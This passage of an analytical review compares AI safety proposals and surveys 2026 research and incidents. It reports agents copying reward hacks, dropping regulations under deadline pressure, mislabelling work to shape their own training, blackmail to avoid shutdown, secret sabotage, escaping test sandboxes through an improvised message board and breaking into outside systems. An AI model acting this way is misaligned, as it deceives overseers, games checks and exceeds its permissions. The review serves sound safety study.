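Monitoring is the third layer. Investigators would look for groups of agents that work together unusually closely and can suddenly solve much harder problems. Some warning thresholds would be secret, because an agent that knew them could stay just below them. The fourth layer is legal and includes insurance, limits on concentrated power, and rules on who is liable when many agents contribute to one harm. Tomašev and colleagues point out that company law already deals with a similar problem by holding a firm responsible for what its employees do together.

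Like Drexler, Tomašev and colleagues would control what passes between the parts, and they think this may make a network easier to govern than a single AGI. But the market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, and every channel that lets them do so could also let them escape. The human checkers may be unable to keep up, and anyone who gained control of the central infrastructure could switch off the safeguards or use them as a weapon. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so the paper suggests certificates that would let safer agents charge more. But an unregulated network would probably still be cheaper to use, and the proposal does little to explain why developers would stay out of it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures don't exist yet.

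### Limits outside the system

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the most important limits on AI come from the society that adopts it. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and restated it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think people should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which help or harm people only once someone puts them to use.

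They divide the path from a new ability to its effects on society into four stages: developers train a model, developers build products with it, users learn what the products can do, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time, and a better model speeds up only some of them. By their account, hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's "thinking" models almost a year after release, until GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

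Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. Their overall approach is resilience, or being ready to respond to harms that nobody predicted. They also warn that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence could make matters much worse, which directly conflicts with Aguirre's closed Gate.

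They don't expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because many obstacles to building and using powerful AI are outside the system. An AI that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for the results of a two-year drug trial. They also judged in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but their main argument doesn't depend on that.

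The argument works well for hospitals and airports but is weaker for internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that made it. A laboratory that uses its own AI for research doesn't have to win over customers and faces few outside rules, though it still needs chips, electricity and time to run experiments.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the speed limits on progress, the claim that control is enough without alignment, and the low priority they give to speculative risks. The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the two sides understand cause and effect so differently that they often talk past each other, and that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely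 wrong than slightly wrong. That is a good reason not to base all safety work on their view, even for someone who thinks it is probably right.

### Different answers to the same acceleration

If a laboratory's agents began to halve the time needed to develop each new model, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect obstacles outside the laboratory to slow the effects, and would still focus on deployment.

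Aguirre would want governments to have prevented this already, by limiting the computing power available to developers and building enforcement into the chips. Such limits would give people more time, but they would work less well if the agents found ways to get more ability out of the same hardware.

Tomašev and colleagues are also trying to prevent a runaway process, but they think it could begin in the network itself. A new planning agent that divided up work better could suddenly make the whole network more capable, even if every other agent stayed the same. They also warn that the network might reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving its parts and the connections between them. Their quotas could slow this down inside a controlled market, but wouldn't limit a laboratory's private agents unless the laboratory adopted similar controls.

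Bengio and colleagues take the danger of an intelligence explosion seriously, because a laboratory could use the computers that trained an AI researcher to run many copies of it, which might leave only a short time between human-level AI and something far more powerful. They would use the Scientist AI to investigate whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, rather than an untrusted agent, which might hide a back door in the code it proposed. This would make the research more trustworthy but not necessarily slower. A very good research tool without goals could still help cause an explosion, as Drexler's services could.

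Sienicki and Sienicki describe recursive improvement as a possible "risk amplifier" that is neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe. They compare the time between important new capabilities with the time people need to assess and respond to each one. If new capabilities arrive every two months and a response takes six, three will arrive before the first response is ready. This may be tolerable if existing restrictions cover the new behaviour, and AI may also speed up the response.

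Focusing on architecture and deployment therefore leaves open how much to prepare for an intelligence explosion, and whether to ban some systems, redesign them, regulate their interactions or mainly adapt to their effects.

| Proposal | Main source of danger | Main remedy | View of an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | High autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system | Ban the full combination, and build tools with guaranteed limits | Prevent it, partly by limiting computing power |
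| Bengio and colleagues, Scientist AI | Superhuman ability in a system with goals and the means to act | Build a predictor without goals, and use it to check agents | Plausible and possibly fast; use the predictor to research safe superintelligence |
| Tomašev and colleagues, *Distributional AGI Safety* | General ability that emerges unnoticed from a network of lesser agents | Controlled markets with four layers of defence | A network could cause a sudden jump; build in limits and emergency brakes |
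| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | Harmful or careless use, and institutions that fail to adapt | Control at the point of use, and resilience | Reject a fast takeoff; outside obstacles would remain |
| Sienicki and Sienicki, failure-mode analysis | Several routes, including misuse and autonomous systems with weak safeguards | Assess the complete deployment, limit access and prepare for recovery | May increase risk, but catastrophe could happen without it |

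## Does the same model become more dangerous in a different setting?

Most of these proposals assume that the tools, goals, memory, permissions and teammates people give a model strongly affect what it does. If they didn't, studying deployment would achieve little, and safety researchers should concentrate on training. Several experiments published in 2026 test this assumption. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI and at a British government institute acted outside their test environments, which gives messier evidence about real systems.

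A good test keeps the model fixed and changes one thing around it. For example, to find out whether a shared notebook makes agents more likely to break a rule, a researcher could run the same model 200 times on the same task with the same instructions. In 100 runs the notebook would contain a colleague's work, and in the other 100, the control group, it would be empty. Without the control group, the researcher couldn't attribute a rule-breaking rate of 30% to the notebook, because the model might break the rule that often anyway. It also helps to preregister the experiment, which means committing to the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing any results. Repeating the experiment with other models shows how much the result depends on the model.

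### Seeing a teammate cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to this design. It reports 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models, with 20,111 agents in total, counting an agent once for each round it played. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions were not to tamper with the tests or tailor code to them, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be completed. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer. A program flagged suspected cheating, and language models then checked the flagged cases without knowing which condition the agent had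 been in.

Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents with the same model into teams that shared a file, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

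That gap probably overstates the effect of the file. These were live teams, and a problem that tempts one agent to cheat is likely to tempt its teammates too, so the agents who saw cheats may have had more tempting problems. In a later experiment, Vaid removed this difficulty by writing the file in advance, and the effect was still very large. Having one accepted cheat in the file instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

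Whether agents copied a cheat depended on its label as well as its code. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. Lone agents, who saw no teammate's cheat, cheated more often when they read that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty file.

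Vaid suggests two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, since it shows that the system tolerates cheating. It may also supply a method, since it shows the agent code that passes a test every honest solution fails. The label experiments support the first explanation, and the fact that some agents copied rejected cheats supports the second. Showing a lone agent a working cheat as an anonymous snippet raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

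The order of events also matters. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the file left the cheat unlabelled, but 82% did if the file marked it as accepted. Vaid connects this with a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which some agents in a research swarm reported a cheat to the others but had no tools to stop it spreading. A reporting channel may therefore be of little use unless the report arrives early or somebody can act on it.

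### Spread through a network

Tomašev and colleagues worry about dangers that arise in networks of agents rather than in any single agent. To test whether cheating could spread from one agent to others, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, while 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code.

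In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds.

The comparison between 44% and 2% is less controlled than the experiments with prepared files, because Vaid did not decide which agents would have cheating neighbours, apart from the six next to the planted cheater. If some problems were more tempting than others, they would have produced both more cheaters and more agents with cheating neighbours. Team size alone doesn't explain the result, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty file. Imitation may not fully explain it either, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty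 test, compared with none of those who saw an empty file.

The effect mostly disappeared when the surroundings changed. Agents that continued in the same conversation were given a second problem with an empty file. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. These results give some support to Drexler's proposal to erase AI critics' memory between jobs.

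Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Passing a faulty test does little harm in itself. The experiments measure how readily agents break an explicit rule, which is relevant to more serious harm but doesn't directly measure it.

### Goals, pressure and consequences

Other experiments keep the model fixed and change its instructions or what it knows about the consequences. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. The company told the assistant to keep costs down, but an environmental regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases. The cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. An assistant complied if it recommended a certified supplier.

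Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt stated the regulation as a command. Compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added that the fine was small and an audit unlikely, but returned to 100% with a large fine and a likely audit. The model seems to have treated the small fine as the price of breaking the rule. With a more neutrally worded rule and a small fine, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8% of runs. That rose to 92% when it was told that the authorities had fined another company.

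Urgency had the most consistent effect. With the neutral wording and the small fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models when an employee mentioned a pressing deadline. A stronger instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash. When a manager gave permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine that Okamoto and colleagues tried.

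They ran each combination only 25 times, so an individual figure could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, but the largest shifts are far bigger than that. The assistants didn't need a hidden goal to break the rule, because the company had given them two conflicting instructions, as companies often do, and small details affected which one they followed.

A model may also act on preferences of its own that only some settings bring out. In 2025, Anthropic reported simulated scenarios in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), includes a better-controlled experiment on how a model behaves when it cares about the result of its work. They asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the other AI had refused because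 the work would either distress AI test subjects or help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

The researchers kept the transcripts and the correct answers the same and changed only one sentence, which described what would happen to the labels. In one version, developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. In the other version, developers would train against the transcripts labelled "compliant", and the error rate fell to 3.3%. For Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, it fell from 85.6% to 16.7%.

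The sentence said that the judge's answer would affect future models. The judge gained no new tools or permissions, but it used its answer to protect behaviour it approved of. A company could miss this problem if it tested the judge in a setting where the labels had no consequences. It could also reduce the problem without retraining the model. When Lynch and colleagues defined "non-compliant" more strictly, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, though the model then often declined to give a label.

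### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release did most of this.

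The agents were trying to pass the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another through an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), partly at OpenAI's offices. It found that about 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, though agents recognized that it was outside their task.

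This figure isn't directly comparable to Vaid's 94% because the incident had no control group. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Such agents may have been unusually easy to recruit. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so those on the board were only a few per cent of the total. Some agents found the board but refused to take part.

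OpenAI later built a better test, which measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on these tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. This is strong evidence that the setting matters, but the prompt and software changed together, so the test doesn't show which one helped.

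It doesn't show that the customer version is safe, either. Suppose one agent in ten would misbehave under test conditions, and one in a thousand would with the extra protection. Among 10,000 protected agents, ten would still misbehave, and a single agent started the main message board. Monitoring could also have reduced the damage. OpenAI had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

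Something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which switches off models' safety filters to test what the models can do. On 28 July its security staff noticed suspicious activity and found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The agents' actions against outsiders failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. AISI says that its test conditions do not reflect how the public uses such models.

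Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during pre-release testing. These similar incidents across companies suggest that a hard cybersecurity test with weakened safeguards is a dangerous setting for many models. But the companies also train their models in similar ways, so we can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of training.

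### Models that behave differently in the same setting

Vaid found that the shared file did not affect one model, Claude Opus 5.5. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, those running Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while most of those running gpt-5.6-luna cheated. The setting alone therefore did not determine what agents did.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found equally large differences between models, but the models ranked in a different order. They trained small models until those models learned to cheat, then showed the small models' code to other models as examples from a teammate. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat 85% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did. Claude Opus 5, a later release than Opus 4.7, copied it 17%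 of the time. Anthropic may have trained the tendency out of newer models, or Vaid's task may have suited Claude better. Some weaker models rarely copied the cheat, perhaps because they couldn't work out how to use it, so a low rate doesn't always mean a model is well behaved.

A model's tendencies can also persist from one setting to another. Okamoto and colleagues found that a model's compliance in their basic experiment predicted its behaviour in the later ones, but its benchmark scores and its developer's account of its training did not. Better instructions don't help every model much. The same legal instruction raised average compliance under pressure by 76 points for Grok but only 7 for Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash.

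Changing the training while keeping the tests the same gives more direct evidence. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) followed models that learned to cheat on their training tasks. When the models began to cheat, they also became more deceptive and more willing to take harmful actions in a range of unrelated tests. Two released Claude models showed none of this behaviour on the same tests.

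Changing the training can also remove a tendency. In a simulated business contest between agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and that it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. The July incident also stemmed partly from training. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication and attempts to probe the test environment both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible.

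A model that behaves well in one setting may behave badly in another. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder tried to hide a payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 helped by altering the company's records in all 20 runs, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 6. In another, an AI research assistant objected to an experiment it had to run. Gemini secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, and DeepSeek in none. The Claude models mostly did well in the fraud simulation but were the worst judges in a labelling experiment. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, partly because they searched for scenarios in which particular models would fail.

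### How much depends on the setting?

The four studies that varied both the setting and the model found large effects from each. The table shows some of the widest gaps, so typical effects are smaller.

| Study and measure | One model in two settings | Different models in the same setting or settings |
|---|---|---|
| Vaid: cheating on a faulty test | gpt-4.1: 9% with no cheat on file, 86% with one accepted cheat | 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, with an accepted cheat on file |
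| Hu and colleagues: copying a teammate's cheat | Claude Opus 4.7: 19% for one kind of cheat, 85% for another | 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 85% for Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Okamoto and colleagues: following a regulation | Grok 4.1 Fast: 8% normally, 92% after hearing of another company's fine | 43.5% to 89.5%, averaged over twelve versions of the rule and fine |
| Lynch and colleagues: giving a false label | Claude Opus 4.8: 3.3% or 74.4%, depending on how developers will use the label | 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 85.6% for Claude Mythos Preview |

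The effects of the model and the setting depend on each other, so we can't use these figures to assign each a fixed share of the risk. In Vaid's experiments, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rises by 77 percentage points when an accepted cheat is on file, while Claude Opus 5.5's does not rise. Replacing gpt-4.1 with Claude lowers the rate by about 9 points when no cheat is on file and by 86 when one is. A company that tested both models alone would think the choice between them hardly mattered.

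The setting therefore matters enough to justify the kind of research Drexler wanted, and ordinary details such as a label in a shared file deserve as much attention as tools and permissions. None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving an agent an extra tool, though proposals such as Aguirre's and Bengio's would restrict tools. The evidence is much better for the effects of instructions and of contact with other agents. Training still matters, because a well-trained model can withstand a setting in which others fail. The safest approach is to test each model in the combination of conditions in which people will use it, including when it can see other agents' work.

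None of these studies tests a system far above human ability, and their results may not carry over to one. If a teammate's cheat influences an agent partly by showing it a method, hiding the cheat would have less effect on a much more capable agent, which could devise its own. Such an agent might also recognize an experiment and behave differently in it. In 12 of its 20 runs as the research assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in a test, although it still interfered secretly in some of those runs. Limits on access work only while the agent can't get around them. OpenAI had tested the isolation around its agents before July 2026, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws.

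## Would competition push developers back to general, autonomous agents?

An architecture protects people only if developers use it. Drexler's services and Bengio's predictor both have drawbacks for users, usually less speed or convenience, so a rival who leaves out the safeguards may win the customers. People were arguing about this long before anyone could buy an AI agent, first about systems that only give advice and later about Drexler's services.

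### Tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute. One of his complaints, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed AGI would be an agent and had hardly considered that it might be a "tool". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it or ask for another. The program has no goal that the driver's choice would serve, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

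Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought practically all existing software could run this way, and that people should therefore expect AGI to be a tool by default.

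He also expected programmers to relax the restrictions over time. A tool would request any extra data it needed, and once some kinds of request had proved safe, programmers could let those skip human review. This is a sensible way to introduce a new system, but each exemption reduces the human's role, so a tool could become an agent without anyone deciding to build one.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) disputed both the safety of such a tool and the claim that most software resembles one. The most valuable advice is often impossible to check. For example, a planning system might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but biologists may have no way to verify the prediction. They would have to take the answer on trust, so their approval would add little protection. Programmers could require plans that people understand, but this would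 reward the system for its effect on people's beliefs, which can go wrong in new ways.

Yudkowsky pointed out that most ordinary software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People think of software as advisory because they see the advisory part. Programmers include a human step when the person's advice is worth the trouble, which it usually isn't.

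Karnofsky had already considered the argument that developers would build agents to outrace their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would not stop to apply the institute's safety theory either, so the right response would be security measures against launching unsafe agents. This is a fair answer to the institute, but it doesn't show that developers will choose tools. His reply also fits a power-hungry programmer better than an ordinary company that drops a slow approval step because nothing has gone wrong for a year.

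Karnofsky later became less confident in the tool approach. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also assumed that programmers could usually see how an algorithm reached its answer, but deep learning seemed to make this extremely hard. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

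### Why agents might outperform tools

The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools both economically and in intelligence.

The economic argument for autonomous agents is that as AI systems get faster, companies have a stronger reason to stop waiting for people. Suppose an AI system takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and an analyst takes ten minutes to approve it. Removing the analyst doubles the speed. If a better system prepares the decision in ten seconds, removing the analyst makes the process about sixty times faster.

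People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may delay a similar change elsewhere, but expects the pressure for it to persist.

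Gwern's economic argument for autonomous agents is most convincing for decisions that are frequent, urgent and easy to reverse. A trading program that waits for approval loses the trade. In chess, time is limited and a bad move loses only the game. Many other decisions are slower and do more damage when they are wrong. A company loses very little by spending an extra week deciding where to build a factory. Drexler argued in his report that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that human oversight adds value in design work.

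The intelligence argument is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose its own data, computations and experiments. Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 tests on ten possible drugs. A fixed plan gives each drug 100 tests. A system that chooses each test after seeing the earlier results might drop the six least promising drugs after 20 tests each, leaving 220 for each of the other four, more than twice as many as under the fixed plan. An AI system faces similar choices internally, such as which training examples to study and how long to work on a hard question.

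Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only report an answer, as a tool does. If it has enough data to learn when other actions help, it will match the tool where they don't and can beat it where they do.

This proof compares only how well the two systems do the task. A company also has to consider the harm an agent might do, and a system that can take more actions can make more kinds of mistakes. Many of the choices Gwern describes also don't require access to the outside world. For example, a service with a bounded task could decide which part of a document to read closely or which simulation to run next.

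Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of Drexler's report in 2019, argued that services that improve one another also benefit from better reasoning, without becoming a single agent. He still agreed with Gwern overall, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services. The intelligence argument gives developers a good reason to let a system choose its own steps within a task, but a much weaker reason to give it a permanent goal or a bank account.

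### Could services compete with one system?

A collection of AI services should be harder to outcompete than a tool, because some of the services can act. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services), still expected the first strongly superhuman AGI to most likely be an agent with open-ended goals, though he found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before then. His main objection was that it is harder to ensure each service is safe by itself as services become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

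A combination of services may not compete, partly because many tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo used his own essay as an example. While writing it, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, and he kept revising that impression. It is hard to see how one service could hold the impression while another wrote the sentences. Ngo accepted that an AGI might have separate parts, but he objected to requiring that people specify those parts, or even understand them, when systems trained as a whole were already beating systems that engineers had designed piece by piece.

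Drexler argued that developers can best build broad abilities by combining focused ones. He later added that skills such as organic chemistry, ancient Greek and traffic planning have few direct connections, so separating them loses little. This is convincing for such distant skills, but less so for the parts of a single essay. Shah took a middle position. He expected collections of services to come first because they need less computing power, but expected a single system to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

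Even tasks that are easy to separate may draw on the same abilities. A tax adviser and a contract lawyer both need to read carefully, reason about exceptions and explain the result to a client. Ngo argued that building these abilities into one system would be more efficient than building them into many services, especially if that system could learn a new job as quickly as a person does. A system that could do that would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

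Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI recommends, or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep paying that person. The company might then merge its AIs into a single system and tell that system to maximize shareholder value, a goal with no stopping point. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models.

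Drexler's point that strategic decisions are slow enough for people to review only partly answers the concern about competition, because review helps little if the reviewer can't improve the decision. Owners may still want to decide what their company is for, and the law can require a named person to answer for what the company does. These reasons for keeping people in charge apply even if machines are better strategists, but owners and lawmakers have to insist on them.

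Something has to coordinate the services. A company entering a new market would need a system to choose which services to use, combine their work and adjust the plan over many months. Ngo thought such a coordinator would need broad knowledge and superhuman planning ability. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Drexler could propose dividing the coordinator into services too, but this only works if coordination divides well.

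In the discussion below Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked what would prevent a service that makes plans for others to carry out from proposing a cure for cancer that involved deceiving anyone who might object. Shah conceded that the plan could be dangerous even if the service had only a bounded task, but he thought the danger would be easier to find and fix in a plan than inside an agent. This is an advantage of separate services, though a developer in a hurry could skip the inspection and connect the planner directly to the system that carries out its plans.

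### The temptation of a decisive lead

Wei Dai also gave a reason for that hurry. Drexler's plan for containing hostile agents assumes a period in which defenders can use advanced services to prepare without opposition. Dai questioned where this period would come from, since someone could connect the services into an agent almost as soon as they existed. Dai thought that the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready might be a compelling motive by itself for many people, even if agents served customers no better than services do.

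Shah suspected Drexler would say that an agent could not provide such a lead, because it would be only slightly more capable than the services everyone else had. Dai replied that, if so, Drexler would not have needed to plan special defences against such an agent. Shah eventually agreed that the disagreement was important and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone.

Drexler accepted that private research tools could also give one group a decisive lead, so a group that wants to dominate may not need an agent. But a government that wrongly believes an agent would give it a decisive lead has the same reason to rush as one that is right. A safer design can't remove that motive, and preventing the race would take something closer to the security measures Karnofsky recommended in 2012.

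### One model for many jobs

Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early language model. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the report had missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. Barnett had read the report as describing separate specialists, each trained from scratch for its own task, though he acknowledged that Drexler may not have intended this.

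He used invented figures to show why the difference matters. Suppose training a specialist for each task costs $1 trillion. Automating ten tasks costs $10 trillion, and companies will probably do it gradually, starting with the most profitable. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Companies can automate almost nothing until someone builds the general model, and then they can automate many tasks very quickly.

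Only a few companies can afford the first step, so most AI products will be versions of a few models and may share their faults. This weakens Drexler's protection against collusion and shared mistakes, which relies on critics that differ from one another. Barnett thought having so few developers might also make the technology easier to control. He still expected some specialization, because a small model adapted to translation is cheaper to run than a general one.

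Drexler revisited his report in the same year and conceded several points. He had envisioned specialized systems behind specialized services, but one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that a general agent would be more complex than a collection of services. He now wrote that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)", because they showed how a single system could have many abilities.

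Drexler's report had also argued that general agents "offer no compelling value". He still believed this, and he attributed the continued interest in them partly to inertia and bragging rights. But he thought language models might make them more accessible than people had expected, and concluded that "their development seems likely". He has left open when people might still want agents, according to a summary posted below *How and why to read Drexler on AI*.

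He kept the idea that a general model can fill a focused role. A company can tell a general model to translate one paragraph and give it no tools for anything else. Barnett's objection therefore defeats the forecast of separately trained specialists, but not the proposal to keep jobs separate. The proposal does lose one of its safeguards, because a general model working as a translator, unlike Drexler's racing car, still has its other abilities. Its limits have to come from its instructions and permissions.

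### The forecasts in 2026

Companies now sell the same general model as a programmer, a research assistant and a customer-service agent, which mostly settles the argument about generality. This supports Ngo's point about shared abilities and Barnett's about cost. It counts against the idea of separate specialist systems, but it fits Drexler's revised view that a general model can provide many services.

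Specialized software is still useful. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs*, a post from the early days of ChatGPT, pointed out that the chatbot played chess worse than a beginner but could beat anyone if it passed the moves to Stockfish, a dedicated chess program. AI agents now use other programs in much the same way. Drexler was right that combinations can outperform a single model, but the general model usually decides which program to use and when, which makes it the kind of coordinator that worried Ngo.

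On autonomy, the evidence favours Yudkowsky and Gwern. Many people still use chatbots mainly for answers, as Karnofsky expected, but developers also sell agents that work for long periods without asking for approval. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark titled a January 2026 issue of his newsletter "My agents are working. Are yours?" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 441*). In the same issue, he credits Drexler with having foreseen that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services, rather than as an "inscrutable independent agent". It is reasonable both to describe AI as working agents and to credit Drexler, because a company can sell an autonomous agent as a service.

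Large teams of agents give each side some support. They show that many complex jobs can be split into parts, which Ngo doubted. But Drexler wanted people to specify and understand the division of labour, and they don't necessarily do so in these teams, because the agents are often copies of one model and another agent may assign their roles. The OpenAI agents that found one another through a message board in July 2026 formed a team that nobody had designed.

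Price may strengthen the case for AI services. Clark quotes the AI company Noeri, which found that a small model directing other models and tools can outperform the leading models at a fraction of the cost. If this holds for ordinary work, competition won't always favour the largest single system. But it would still favour a coordinator, and a cheap coordinator may be just as hard to supervise as an expensive one.

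Noeri also describes most current AI as "trained once and then frozen". That supports Drexler, who wanted developers to separate learning from use. But the company presents the freezing as a weakness and is building systems that keep learning after deployment. If customers prefer those systems, developers will have a commercial reason to give up the separation.

The critics' forecast has the least support so far on goals. Customers mostly give agents jobs with an end, such as fixing a fault or writing a report, and seldom tell one to maximize profits forever. This favours Drexler, but it is less reassuring than he hoped. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test. That job had a clear end, but it didn't limit the means they could use, so it didn't prevent them from taking unauthorized access.

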